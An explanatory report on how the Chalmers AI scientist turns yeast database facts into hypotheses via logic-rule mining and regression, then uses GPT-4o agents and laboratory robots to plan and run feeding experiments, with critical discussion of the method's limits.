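# How the Chalmers AI scientist's closed discovery loop works

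## What did the Chalmers researchers build?

The Chalmers AI scientist is a set of computer programs and laboratory robots that studies brewer's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. The programs form hypotheses about how nutrients alter the yeast's tolerance of harmful chemicals and plan experiments to test those hypotheses. Robots do most of the laboratory work, and further programs analyse the measurements. The term "AI scientist" covers any system that proposes hypotheses, tests them with physical or computational experiments and interprets the results. "Robot scientist" is the older name for an AI scientist with laboratory robots. Seven researchers, most of them at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden, built the Chalmers system. The senior author, Ross King, had earlier developed the robot scientists Adam and Eve.

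Chalmers announced the system on 30 September 2026. The university's news article, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), described a "closed-loop AI laboratory". In a closed loop, the results of one experiment determine the next question or test. Ievgeniia Tiukova, one of the authors, said in the article that the AI scientist "actively generates new scientific knowledge", whereas other tools only support decisions. She and King both said that, for now, such systems will augment human scientists rather than replace them.

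The press covered the story within two days. On 1 October the Swedish trade outlet Evertiq published *Chalmers AI-robot kan forska helt själv* (2026), which means "Chalmers AI robot can do research all by itself". A day later Euronews described "minimal human input" in *Swedish researchers create an 'AI scientist'* (2026). That description is more accurate, since people still checked every plan for safety and did some of the laboratory chores.

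The main findings had been public for about fifteen months before the announcement. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2025) posted a first version of the paper, *Agentic AI Integrated with Scientific Knowledge*, as a preprint in June 2025. Its abstract already listed the two interactions highlighted in the later journal abstract, one involving the chemical spermine and the other formic acid. The *Journal of the Royal Society Interface* received the paper on 12 January 2026 and accepted it on 15 May, according to the printed article. *Knowledge models and inference frameworks for scientific discovery* (Gower, 2026), a doctoral thesis that contains the paper, gives the acceptance date as 8 May. The journal version (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) kept the same title and came out in the summer. Its typeset pages are dated 26 June, and a reader at Chalmers downloaded it from the journal's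 site on 21 August.

### One turn of the loop

The system starts from about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast. A program searches them for logical rules, each of which picks out a group of yeast strains that share a trait, such as poor resistance to lithium. A statistical model links a rule to an amino acid that those strains tend to contain in unusually large or small amounts, and this link becomes the hypothesis. A language model writes a plan for testing it, and a person checks the plan for safety. Robots then mix the cultures and grow them for 20 hours while an instrument tracks their growth. Next, a mass spectrometer measures small molecules from inside the cells, and a statistical analysis shows whether the result fits the hypothesis. The hypothesis, plan and results go into a database, and the measurements can supply a new hypothesis, which enters at the start of the loop.

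The system uses the language model only after the rule search and the statistical model have produced a hypothesis. The language model then works out how to test it.

The system also uses only one language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a version dated 6 August 2024. Wik writes of "large language models", and Brunnsåker and colleagues of "LLM-based agents" (LLM stands for large language model), which could suggest several different models in discussion. An agent here is a role that the researchers give to the model, with its own instructions. The first agent explains the hypothesis and drafts a plan, the second picks the best of several drafts, and the third turns the chosen draft into a file that other programs can process. The model version was more than two years old when Chalmers made its announcement, so the study may not reflect what newer language models can do in a laboratory.

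### Yeast, genes and metabolites

Yeast is a single-celled organism, but its cells have a nucleus, as human cells do, so biologists class both as eukaryotes. *Genesis* (2024), a paper from the same research group, puts the last common ancestor of yeast and humans at around one billion years ago and argues that most of what is true of yeast is also true of human cells. "Most" may be an overstatement, but the similarity is well established for basic cell machinery. *Automating Hypothesis Generation and Testing* (Brunnsåker, 2025), the lead author's doctoral thesis, gives the control of cell division and the core pathways of metabolism as examples.

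The practical reasons for using yeast are at least as strong. Yeast grows fast, costs little, tolerates rough handling and is easy to modify genetically. In 1996 it became the first eukaryote with a fully sequenced genome. Biologists have since recorded a great deal about it in orderly public databases, which a system that begins by searching a database needs. Much about yeast is still unknown, however. It has about 6,000 genes, so testing every possible pair would take 6,000 × 5,999 ÷ 2, or roughly 18 million, experiments.

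Much of the existing knowledge comes from removing genes one at a time. Researchers have built collections of yeast strains that each lack one known gene, called deletion strains, and these collections cover most of the genome. Brunnsåker compares the method to learning how a car works without a manual, by removing one part at a time and trying to drive. The car won't start without its battery, but removing the muffler only makes it louder. A missing radiator may make no difference until the weather turns hot, and losing a gene may likewise have a visible effect only when the cell is under stress.

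The researcher observes the phenotype of such a strain, meaning its observable traits, like how fast the cells grow, what shape they have, and how well they withstand a given chemical. A typical database entry links a missing gene to a changed trait, for instance decreased resistance to lithium.

The AI scientist takes its facts from deletion strains, but its robots grow only one reference strain, whose single missing gene makes no difference under these conditions, and vary what goes into the culture. Losing a gene may disturb many things in a cell at once, so if strains with poor lithium resistance also tend to be low in some amino acid, the shortage may cause the poor resistance, or something else may cause both. Adding the amino acid to otherwise ordinary cells tests whether the amino acid itself has any effect.

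Cells build proteins from twenty standard amino acids. Amino acids are metabolites, which are small molecules that a cell makes or uses. The reference strain can make all its own amino acids. The study's standard growth medium contains none, so the cells get them from outside only when the robot adds them.

Metabolomics is the measurement of many metabolites at once. It is usually done with a mass spectrometer, which gives molecules an electric charge and separates them by their mass-to-charge ratio. Software can then identify many of the molecules from the resulting signals and estimate how much of each was present. Brunnsåker notes that biologists tend to regard metabolomics as the molecular data closest to the phenotype, because metabolite levels reflect what the cell has been doing and not just what its genes would allow. But the levels are volatile, which makes the measurements noisy.

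The Chalmers system relies on metabolomics data both before and after each experiment. It links a logical rule to an amino acid using an older set of measurements, which another research group made on thousands of deletion strains. New measurements after each experiment show whether the added amino acid built up inside the cells, and they can reveal other metabolites worth testing.

### What the logic and the language model each contribute

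In this system, a logic program is a rule in formal logic that describes a set of cells by their recorded traits. One rule from the study picks out cells that have decreased resistance to lithium when treated with 0.1 molar lithium chloride. The system finds these rules through inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches a database of facts for patterns and expresses them in logic. Each term in a rule comes from an ontology, a controlled vocabulary with defined relations between its terms. A biologist can therefore read the rule, look up its terms and trace the rule back to the records behind it.

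As Brunnsåker points out, a rule like this only describes which strains fit it and has no testable consequence on its own. The statistical link provides one: in the lithium case, the model associated the rule with low levels of the amino acid arginine, which suggests that extra arginine might restore the cells' resistance.

An abstract statement can't be tested on yeast until someone chooses the compounds and concentrations and decides which cultures to compare. Gower says this step is rarely straightforward and takes some creativity, and considers it an ideal use for a language model. Such a model has learned statistical patterns from vast amounts of text and can turn the statement into a concrete plan, within the limits set by its instructions.

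Language models are also known to produce plausible but unfounded statements and to handle formal logic unreliably. The researchers therefore left the logic to software designed for it and had other programs check the language model's output before any experiment. Brunnsåker and colleagues argue that this combination makes the results more coherent and easier to audit than those of systems that rely on language models alone. The argument is reasonable, and the system does leave an audit trail, but the article does not compare it with a language model planning the same experiments without the logic software.

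### The question behind each experiment

Every experiment in the study tests whether adding a nutrient supplement changes the yeast's resistance to a stressor. The stressor is a substance that slows the yeast's growth, such as caffeine, formic acid or a very concentrated sugar solution. The supplement, which the paper calls the intervention, is one of the standard twenty amino acids in every case but one, which uses the metabolite aminoadipate instead.

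The relevant measure is the interaction effect, the part of the combined result that the separate effects of the stressor (caffeine) and the supplement (arginine) do not explain. Caffeine alone slows the yeast's growth, and extra arginine may slow it a little too, so poor growth with both would not be enough to show an interaction.

Brunnsåker and colleagues write the general form of a hypothesis as A → B, where A and B are states of the organism. To test the hypothesis, the laboratory must be able to bring about A and measure B. The arrow means that an intervention to achieve state A will lead to an observation of state B, and that B will not appear without that intervention. An optional third clause adds that some alternative intervention will not produce B either. This alternative is the negative control, here usually a different amino acid. It helps rule out the possibility that any amino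 acid would have had the same effect.

Gower shows how a vague idea narrows down to something a robot can test, using arginine and caffeine as the example:

- Yeast grows differently in some conditions than in others.
- The growth of yeast under a chemical depends on the concentration of an amino acid inside the cells.
- In the presence of caffeine, yeast with raised arginine inside its cells grows less than yeast with normal arginine.
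- Over 20 hours, yeast with 5 millimolar caffeine and 5 millimolar arginine has a smaller area under its growth curve than yeast with the same caffeine and no added arginine.

The area under the growth curve, or AUC, is a single number for how much and how fast a culture grew. The fourth statement is precise enough to test, but it is about arginine in the culture, while the third is about arginine inside the cells. To connect them, Gower needs an auxiliary hypothesis that adding 5 millimolar arginine to the culture raises the concentration inside the cells. Each experiment therefore tests both whether the supplement accumulates in the cells and whether that accumulation changes resistance. Growth can change as predicted even if the amino acid never builds up, as happened in the study, and the result then doesn't support the reasoning behind the prediction. This is why the experiments measure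 metabolites as well as growth.

The arginine hypothesis also had to be adjusted. The database suggested that less arginine in the cells goes with more resistance to caffeine, but the robots can only add substances and can't directly lower the level of an amino acid inside a cell. The experiment therefore tested the inverse, that more arginine brings less resistance. Three of the nine hypotheses in the study were reversed this way. The reversal is harmless if resistance changes linearly with the amino acid level, as the statistical model assumes, but Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold everywhere in biology. For example, a cell could well suffer from a shortage of arginine but be unaffected by a surplus.

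The researchers call these hypotheses simple. The database also yields other kinds, and the notation can express several stresses at once. But when the researchers tried such combinations in testing, the language model sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong or misinterpreted how the conditions were combined.

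## How does it turn yeast databases into testable hypotheses?

The system stores its facts about yeast in Datalog, a database language in which every entry is a logical statement. One entry might state that a strain lacking a certain gene is less resistant to lithium, and another that a certain gene codes for an enzyme that acts on glutamine. Because all the entries have the same form, a single query can combine different kinds of fact, for example to find every gene whose loss weakens resistance to lithium and whose enzyme acts on glutamine. Brunnsåker and colleagues took the roughly 60,000 statements from public sources, which they downloaded on 9 December 2024.

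### Where the facts come from

The *Saccharomyces* Genome Database supplies data on the traits of deletion strains. Its records use terms from the Ascomycete Phenotype Ontology, which covers yeasts and related fungi. A record generally has four parts: the type of mutant, the trait, a qualifier such as "decreased", and the type of experiment. The terms form a hierarchy, so a program can treat resistance to chemicals as one kind of stress resistance.

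Those records identify chemicals by their names in ChEBI (Chemical Entities of Biological Interest), which gives each small molecule a standard identifier and a place in a classification. The STITCH database adds facts about which yeast proteins interact with which compounds. The last source is Yeast9, a model of yeast metabolism that the research community maintains. Researchers mostly use such models for simulation, but the Chalmers system uses Yeast9 as a list of facts. Brunnsåker explains that a program can read such a model as a network that connects genes to the reactions their enzymes catalyse, and those reactions to metabolites.

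Brunnsåker and colleagues kept only facts about traits that their laboratory could test, such as resistance to chemicals, the build-up of compounds and sensitivity to the environment. A rule about the shape of yeast colonies would not be testable, because the laboratory's robots grow cells in liquid. The facts also had to come from systematic mutation sets, in which researchers test a whole collection of strains in the same way.

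The article does not give a reason for the second filter, but it makes sense because the system later treats a missing record as a "no". If nobody has grown a certain strain in lithium, the system treats it the same as a strain that grew normally. Systematic tests leave fewer of these gaps than a literature in which each laboratory studies its favourite genes, though some remain.

The search had access to the facts about proteins and metabolic reactions, but these facts played no visible part in the experiments. Brunnsåker and colleagues mention them as material for other kinds of hypothesis.

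### How the program finds rules

In its usual form, inductive logic programming starts with background knowledge B and a set of examples E, and looks for a rule h that explains the examples:

B ∧ h ⊨ E

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⊨ means "logically implies". The background knowledge alone should not imply the examples, and the rule should not contradict anything known. Often there are also negative examples, which stop the program from choosing a rule that covers everything.

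The Chalmers search relaxes this a good deal, with no negative examples and no particular outcome to explain. The examples are the deleted genes, and the program keeps any rule that describes enough of them, a method called frequent pattern mining. The program does not look at amino acids at this stage, so the rules it keeps are common but not necessarily interesting.

The search runs on Aleph, a general engine for inductive logic programming, which here uses a simplified version of the WARMR algorithm. Ross King presented WARMR in 2001 with Ashwin Srinivasan and Luc Dehaspe as a tool for mining chemical data.

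Logic allows an enormous number of possible rules, so the researchers have to restrict the search before it starts. This restriction, called a language bias, specifies which kinds of statement a rule may contain and how they may connect. *Interpreting protein abundance in Saccharomyces cerevisiae through relational learning* (2024), an earlier paper by Brunnsåker and three colleagues that used the same method, allowed statements of the form regulates(+Gene, −Gene, #Type). The plus sign marks a gene that the rule has already mentioned, the minus sign a new gene that the statement introduces, and the hash sign a fixed value such as "activates". With statements like these, the program could produce elaborate rules. One in Brunnsåker's thesis picks out genes that code for an enzyme acting on glutamine and are controlled by a protein in the mitochondrion, the part of the cell that handles respiration.

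The later system's rules are simpler because the researchers designed them around the laboratory's equipment. According to Gower, they started with the hardware because it was the least flexible part, listed the experiments it could perform, and then chose the form of the rules to match. A laboratory with different equipment could change these forms.

The bottom clause, which is the most specific rule that covers a given example or group of examples, further restricts the search. It is in effect a list of everything on record about those examples. The program makes its candidate rules by selecting conditions from this list, so it doesn't waste time on combinations that nobody has observed. Brunnsåker and colleagues built the bottom clause from the 25 genes with the most recorded phenotypes. This is practical, but a trait absent from all 25 can't appear in any rule, however many other strains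 share it. The strains with the longest records may also be unusual, since a cell that has lost a gene with a very general function is likely to do badly in many tests.

The program searches from general patterns to specific ones. It first counts how many strains each of the broadest patterns covers. It discards those that cover too few, adds one condition to each of the others, and counts again. Discarding a rare pattern early is safe because an extra condition can only remove strains from it. If only one strain is weak against both lithium and caffeine, then at most one can be weak against lithium, caffeine and spermine.

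In the 2024 study, a pattern had to cover at least 0.025% of the examples. For a collection of about 4,700 strains, that is slightly more than one, so two strains would have been enough. The study also allowed up to ten conditions per rule and at most 2,048 rules in total. The later search may have used other limits.

### A toy case

Suppose there are only five deletion strains, with these facts on record:

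| Missing gene | Recorded traits |
|---|---|
| G1 | decreased resistance to lithium at 0.1 molar; decreased resistance to caffeine |
| G2 | decreased resistance to lithium at 0.1 molar |
| G3 | decreased resistance to lithium at 0.3 molar; increased resistance to formic acid |
| G4 | decreased resistance to caffeine |
| G5 | increased resistance to formic acid |

In this example, the minimum frequency is two strains out of five. The language bias allows a rule to give the direction of a change in resistance, then the chemical, then the concentration, and to combine two traits. G1 and G3 supply the bottom clause because they have the most records. Between them they happen to show every trait in the table, but a trait shared only by G2 and G5 would never have entered the search.

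The program begins with "decreased resistance to some chemical", which covers G1, G2, G3 and G4, and "increased resistance to some chemical", which covers G3 and G5. It keeps both but drops their combination because it covers only G3.

Next the program names the chemicals. Decreased resistance to lithium covers G1, G2 and G3, decreased resistance to caffeine covers G1 and G4, and increased resistance to formic acid covers G3 and G5. All three patterns pass. The program never tries combining decreased resistance to lithium with increased resistance to formic acid, because the broader version of that pattern has already failed.

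Adding a concentration to the lithium rule splits it into two. The 0.1 molar version is kept because it covers both G1 and G2. Two other patterns are dropped because each covers only one gene: the 0.3 molar version, which covers G3, and sensitivity to both lithium and caffeine, which covers G1.

Six rules remain, but "increased resistance to some chemical" and "increased resistance to formic acid" cover exactly the same strains, G3 and G5, so no later calculation could distinguish them. The Chalmers system breaks such ties by scoring the rules' vocabulary and keeping the most detailed rule. Here it keeps the formic acid rule, which leaves five.

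The real search produced 735 distinct rules. Of these, 390 mapped uniquely to strains for which the researchers had amino acid measurements.

### How the rules acquire amino acids

The measurements came from another group's study, *Functional Metabolomics Describes the Yeast Biosynthetic Regulome* (Mülleder, Calvani and colleagues, 2016), which recorded how amino acid levels in yeast cells changed when individual genes were missing. More than a third of yeast's coding genes contributed to the cell's production of its building blocks. Deleting genes with similar functions also produced characteristic amino acid patterns. This is encouraging for the Chalmers approach because strains that share a weakness may also share an amino acid pattern.

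Brunnsåker and colleagues used data on 4,678 of these strains. They turned each rule into a column in a table, with one row per strain, and entered a 1 where the rule covers the strain and a 0 where it does not. This is known as propositionalisation, and it converts logic into numbers that an ordinary statistical model can use. The model then predicts the level of one amino acid from the whole row of ones and zeros:

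ŷ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

Here ŷ is the predicted level, β₀ is a baseline, each x is 1 if a rule covers the strain and 0 if it doesn't, and each other β is the coefficient of that rule. A negative coefficient means that strains covered by the rule tend to contain less of the amino acid than expected from the rest of their row.

For the toy case, take arginine with a baseline of 10 in arbitrary units, and suppose the coefficients are −2 for "weak against lithium", +1 for "weak against caffeine" and 0 for "strong against formic acid". The predictions are then:

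| Missing gene | Weak against lithium | Weak against caffeine | Strong against formic acid | Predicted arginine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 − 2 + 1 = 9 |
| G2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| G3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 − 2 + 0 = 8 |
| G4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 + 1 = 11 |
| G5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 + 0 = 10 |

With 390 rules, an ordinary regression would give nearly every rule some small coefficient, much of it noise. The researchers used ElasticNet, a form of regression that charges a price for coefficients. It chooses them to minimise

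(1/2n) Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ [α Σ|β| + ((1 − α)/2) Σβ²]

where n is the number of strains and y the measured level. The first term is the prediction error. The rest is the penalty, whose overall size depends on λ, and α sets the balance between its two parts. The part with absolute values pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero. The part with squares shares the weight among columns that resemble each other, which is useful here because so many rules overlap, as "weak against lithium" and "weak against lithium at 0.1 molar" do.

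Suppose λ is 0.1 and α is 0.5. Raising the coefficient for formic acid in the toy case from 0 to 0.2 would add 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.04), or 0.011, to the penalty. Unless the change reduces the error term by more than 0.011, zero is the better choice.

The researchers fitted the model by tenfold cross-validation. They divided the strains into ten parts, fitted the model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. They then averaged the ten sets of coefficients and scaled the averages so that the largest absolute value was 1. In the toy case, this would turn −2, +1 and 0 into −1, +0.5 and 0.

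They also discarded any amino acid that the model could not predict. The measure for this is R², which equals

1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average level. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means that the model does no better than guessing the average every time, and a negative value means that it does worse. Brunnsåker and colleagues removed amino acids with a negative R² on the strains held back for testing. This is a low bar, since a model that explained one per cent of the variation would pass.

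Sixteen of the twenty standard amino acids remained. Judging by a chart in Brunnsåker's thesis, the missing four are cysteine, glycine, phenylalanine and tryptophan.

Finally, the system dropped every pairing of a rule and an amino acid that had a coefficient of zero. The remaining 1,933 pairings, about 31% of the 390 × 16 = 6,240 possible, are the system's hypotheses.

The count of 1,933 hypotheses is impressive but probably generous. The order of the researchers' description suggests that they removed zero coefficients after averaging the ten fits. If so, a rule with a nonzero coefficient in only one fit would normally still count, with a small weight. Brunnsåker and colleagues also call the hypotheses "independent", but they come from at most 390 rules, so the average rule is linked to about five amino acids. The chart in Brunnsåker's thesis shows how much the amino acids' rules overlap,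 and separates shared rules whose coefficients have the same sign from those whose coefficients don't.

The overlap makes it harder to choose which amino acid to add in an experiment. If weak lithium resistance goes with low levels of several amino acids, arginine may only be correlated with the one that affects resistance. The system picks the negative control from the amino acids with a coefficient of zero for the rule in question, so the control can't show whether another of the linked amino acids would have had the same effect.

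### One rule, translated

The lithium rule has three conditions:

- ExhibitsPhenotype(A, Decreased Resistance, B, C): the cells A have decreased resistance to something, B, under some condition, C.
- CompoundName(B, Lithium(+1)): the something is lithium, in the form of an ion with a single positive charge.
- Condition(C, Treatment: 0.1M Lithium Chloride): the condition is treatment with 0.1 molar lithium chloride.

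The regression gave this rule a negative coefficient for arginine, meaning that strains that grow poorly in 0.1 molar lithium chloride tend to have less arginine inside them. The researchers infer from this that less arginine means less resistance. As with caffeine, the experiment tests the inverse, that adding arginine should restore resistance to lithium.

The same reasoning works for any rule about resistance. The prediction depends on the sign of the coefficient and on whether the strains are weak or strong:

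| Strains covered by the rule | Amino acid level in those strains | Expected effect of adding the amino acid | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak | low | more resistance | arginine and lithium |
| strong | low | less resistance | arginine and caffeine |
| weak | high | less resistance | glutamate and spermine |
| strong | high | more resistance | proline and lactic acid |

Gower writes the general form of a hypothesis as "±amino acid accumulation → phenotype". This reverses the direction of the regression, in which the trait was the input and the amino acid level was the output. In the hypothesis, the amino acid is the cause.

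### From a correlation to a feeding experiment

A correlation among deletion strains is weak support for such a causal claim. Brunnsåker warns in the thesis that a feature can predict an outcome reliably without being part of the mechanism, for instance because something further upstream drives both. The 2016 measurements give some reason to take this seriously. Mülleder and colleagues found that the genes influencing biosynthesis were in particular those for chromatin (the packaging of DNA), protein synthesis, and transport within the cell, which are all very general functions.

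The vacuole, for example, is a compartment where yeast stores unwanted metal ions and much of its arginine. If a missing gene damages the vacuole, arginine levels could fall and lithium could become more harmful at the same time, but adding arginine to the culture would not repair the vacuole.

The word "restore" is also misleading. The rule describes strains that are sensitive to lithium and low in arginine, but the experiment uses the reference strain, which has no such shortage. The experiment therefore tests whether extra arginine makes ordinary cells more resistant to lithium than usual. Feeding arginine to the lithium-sensitive strains would be closer to the original observation.

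Even if arginine does matter, the supplement must first build up inside the cell. A cell that gets an amino acid from outside may make less of its own or convert the extra supply into something else. The researchers report that in three of their experiments, the supplement did not raise the internal level as intended. Where resistance still changed, a compound that the cells made from the supplement may have been responsible. In the lithium experiment, the higher dose of arginine did raise the internal level, but resistance hardly changed.

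The method also assumes that the amount of an amino acid matters, rather than its flux, the rate at which the cell makes and uses it. Two strains may contain equal amounts of glutamate while one makes and uses it far more quickly. If resistance to a chemical depends on that rate, measurements of the amount can miss the connection or be misleading.

Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge both this limit and the assumption of linearity. Linearity is harmless for a single rule, since a column of ones and zeros has only two values and a straight line always fits through two points. It matters more when a strain fits several rules, because the model adds their effects together. It matters most in an experiment, because the regression reflects differences in amino acid levels among living mutants, and a supplement may push the level well outside that range, where no data support a straight line.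 The researchers write that models of flux or nonlinear effects might predict better, but they accept the simplification because such models could produce hypotheses that are harder to understand and explain.

The hypotheses can still be useful even if most are wrong, as long as the experiments are sound. An experiment on arginine and lithium gives the same result whether the idea came from a regression or a hunch. But experiments are expensive, so the source of the hypotheses should at least do better than chance. The article does not establish that it does. To show this, the researchers would have had to run a comparable set of experiments on randomly chosen pairs of amino acids and stressors, and count how often those produced an effect in the direction chosen beforehand.

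### Which hypotheses reached the laboratory

The ranking matters a great deal because there were 1,933 hypotheses and only a handful of experiments. Brunnsåker and colleagues considered only hypotheses that pair a chemical stressor with a nutrient, the most common type. According to the article, the system then selected the hypothesis with the highest weight (the scaled coefficient) for each amino acid.

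Taken literally, this would give sixteen experiments, one for each amino acid. The study tested hypotheses from the list on only five: arginine, glutamate, glutamine, lysine and proline. It tested two of them twice, arginine with caffeine and lithium, and glutamate with spermine and formic acid. A second hypothesis about proline, also involving formic acid, needed no new experiment because the researchers already had suitable data. Only one hypothesis per amino acid can have the highest weight, so the others presumably came from further down the list. The article's main text doesn't explain the repeats or why the other eleven amino acids were left out. The selection may have depended partly on which compounds the laboratory had in stock, since a later choice of metabolite in the same study depended on what was available locally.

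The weight is also of limited use for choosing experiments. The weights were probably scaled separately for each amino acid. If so, every amino acid has one rule with a weight of 1 or −1, however poorly the model predicts that amino acid. The weights can then rank the rules for arginine, but they can't show whether the best rule for arginine is better than the best rule for lysine.

The weight also doesn't reflect how surprising a result would be. One of the selected hypotheses was about glutamate and formic acid, and other researchers had already reported that glutamate affects yeast's tolerance of that acid. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that a larger version of the system would need stricter selection to gain as much information as possible from each run, and they suggest borrowing methods from decision theory and information theory.

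## What do the language models do?

A selected hypothesis specifies an amino acid, a stressor and the effect the amino acid should have on resistance to the stressor. It gives no dose for the amino acid, often none for the stressor, and no list of cultures to compare. The three GPT-4o agents, which this report calls the planner, the selector and the formaliser, supply these details. The names "planner" and "formaliser" come from a diagram in Gower's thesis, which shows no separate selector.

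Each agent is a request that a Python program sends to OpenAI, with its own instructions and material. Gower reports, without giving figures, that GPT-4o was more reliable when the researchers split the work between agents. This is plausible, since a model that must explain a hypothesis, compare plans and produce exact formatting in one reply can go wrong in more ways.

### Drafting the plan

The planner's request includes a standard text on the scientific background, the laboratory's protocols and the limits of its equipment. The program adds one hypothesis and asks for a detailed explanation and a basic plan for testing it.

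One of the limits is that an experiment may raise the level of an amino acid but not lower it. According to Gower, this is why the caffeine hypothesis was reversed. The reversal seems to have happened at the planning stage, so GPT-4o probably had to reverse both halves of the hypothesis correctly.

Much of the plan is settled before GPT-4o starts. Every experiment uses the same strain and growing time, and normally the same medium, while the hypothesis supplies the amino acid and the stressor. The lithium rule also specifies the stressor's dose, but the plan had to set the dose for caffeine because the caffeine rule doesn't include one.

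The plan for caffeine led to eight groups of cultures, which Brunnsåker lists in the thesis. The robots grew yeast in four nutrient settings: no supplement, 0.1 millimolar arginine, 5 millimolar arginine, and 5 millimolar alanine as the negative control. They tested each setting with and without 5 millimolar caffeine. The groups without caffeine show what the amino acids do by themselves, and the alanine dose matches the higher arginine dose so that the two are comparable.

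Each group also has a short description, such as "High arginine supplementation with caffeine treatment". GPT-4o probably wrote these, because the phrasing varies more than a fixed template would allow. For example, the untreated cultures are called a "baseline condition" in the caffeine experiment and "baseline growth" in the spermine experiment.

Two other experiments in the thesis have the same eight-group layout but different doses, all in millimolar:

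| Experiment | Stressor | Lower supplement dose | Higher supplement dose | Negative control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine and caffeine | 5 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| Glutamate and spermine | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Glutamate and formic acid | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The identical layout suggests that the standard text specified it. If so, GPT-4o's main practical contribution was choosing the doses. Some were good choices, such as the caffeine dose, which cut growth by about half and so left room for the supplement to raise or lower it.

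The arginine doses were less useful. Doses of 0 and 0.1 millimolar are almost the same compared with 5, so the experiment can show whether a lot of arginine has an effect, but not whether the effect rises steadily with the dose. The spermine experiment, with glutamate at 0, 5 and 10 millimolar, is better for testing that. Because the method assumes straight-line relationships, evenly spaced doses would have been an easy way to check the assumption.

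### Choosing the negative control

The system selects each rule's negative control from the amino acids whose regression coefficient for that rule is zero. An average rule has about eleven such amino acids out of the sixteen.

Brunnsåker and colleagues don't explain in the article's main text how the system chooses among the candidates. Alanine was the control in five of the seven new experiments on hypotheses from the original list, and leucine and valine were each the control in one. The choice was therefore probably not random, and it may have depended on what was in stock.

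An average weight of exactly zero is a fairly strict criterion, since it normally means that the rule had no weight in any of the ten fits. But a rule can have no weight either because it is unrelated to the amino acid or because another, overlapping rule already accounts for the connection.

A zero coefficient also applies to only one rule, and several rules can involve the same stressor. For example, an amino acid could have a zero coefficient for "weak against lithium at 0.1 molar" and a nonzero one for "weak against lithium". It would then qualify as a control in a lithium experiment even though the system's data connect it to lithium.

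Something like this happened when the researchers tested aminoadipate against formic acid. The control was proline, but one of the system's own hypotheses was that proline lowers resistance to formic acid. The rule for the aminoadipate experiment came from new measurements rather than the yeast databases, so it may have had no regression coefficients. The article's main text doesn't explain how the system chose proline. It would be safer to exclude as a control every amino acid that has a nonzero coefficient for any rule about the same stressor. This would be easy to program because the ontology gives each chemical a single identifier.

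Even a well-chosen control can affect resistance, as several did in this study, because a large dose may affect ordinary cells even when the coefficient among mutants is zero.

Brunnsåker and colleagues name alanine as the control in the experiment on glutamate and formic acid, but a figure in Brunnsåker's thesis labels it arginine in most places and alanine in one. The stored experiment file should show which is correct.

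### Picking the best draft

The program uses language models to generate several versions of the explanation and plan from the same context. These can differ because the models generate text partly at random. The selector compares the versions for relevance to yeast physiology, safety and faithfulness to the context. A person then checks the chosen plan for safety.

Having several drafts helps against occasional mistakes, because if one draft in five contains an error, the selector will usually have sound alternatives. It helps much less when GPT-4o makes the same error in every draft, such as misinterpreting the hypothesis. GPT-4o is both the planner and the selector, so it may well repeat the error when it compares the drafts.

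Brunnsåker also describes prompts that ask for an informative experiment, and gives as an example "select the hypothesis likely to be the most informative". This takes the place of a formal calculation that the thesis outlines. In information theory, the information in an outcome x is

I(x) = −log p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of that outcome, so a surprising result carries more information than an expected one. An ideal system would estimate the average information from each possible experiment, divide it by the cost and choose the experiment with the highest ratio.

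Suppose an experiment has two possible results that are equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, its expected information is 1 bit. If one result has a probability of 90%, the expected information is only

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

The more uncertain experiment is therefore the better choice unless it costs more than about twice as much (1 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 2.1).

A prompt that asks for the most informative option may lead to a sensible choice, but it leaves no probabilities or costs to check. Brunnsåker considers the experiments in the thesis too few to warrant the full calculation, which is fair for eight experiments but would not be for hundreds.

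### Turning the plan into a file

The chosen plan is in English and is, in Gower's description, more or less what one might hand to a human scientist. Laboratory robots need something more exact. The formaliser therefore rewrites the plan in JSON, a text format that stores data in labelled fields. A simplified file for the caffeine experiment, with invented field names, could look like this:

```
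{
  "stressor": {"name": "caffeine", "dose_mM": 5},
  "supplement": {"name": "L-arginine", "doses_mM": [0.1, 5]},
  "negative_control": {"name": "L-alanine", "dose_mM": 5}
}
```

The system checks the file against the original context and hypothesis. If it fails any check, the formaliser produces a new file, up to three times. Brunnsåker and colleagues don't list the individual checks in the main text, but a program can easily confirm that the supplement is the amino acid in the hypothesis, that the laboratory stocks each compound and that no dose is negative.

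A program could also check the direction of the prediction, which follows mechanically from the rule and the sign of its coefficient. For example, it could reject a file that predicted extra arginine would raise resistance to caffeine.

Repeating a failed attempt works well for random errors. If the formaliser made independent errors in one file out of five, the chance of four bad files in a row would be 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. But if the plan caused the error, all four files could have the same fault.

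The order of the steps leaves a small gap in the safety review. A person approves the English plan, but the robots follow a JSON file that GPT-4o writes afterwards. If the formaliser changed 5 millimolar to 50, the robots would run an experiment that the person had not approved, unless the automatic checks caught the error. The scientific harm would be limited, because the statistical analysis reads its doses from the same file and so would use the dose the robots dispensed.

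Newer models need such checks too. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes a project in which OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a remotely operated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Software checked that each machine-written experiment was properly specified. Scientific American reports that after the team gave GPT-5 access to new reagents, the model included so many of them that it set the amount of water to a negative number. A language model can make this kind of mistake in an otherwise competent plan, though a biologist would see at once that a negative amount is impossible.

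### What GPT-4o leaves to other programs

GPT-4o did not come up with the study's hypotheses. Even the aminoadipate hypothesis, which did not start from the yeast databases, came from a regression on new metabolite measurements. Conventional statistical software, not GPT-4o, estimates the effects, and Brunnsåker and colleagues use that analysis to decide whether a hypothesis holds.

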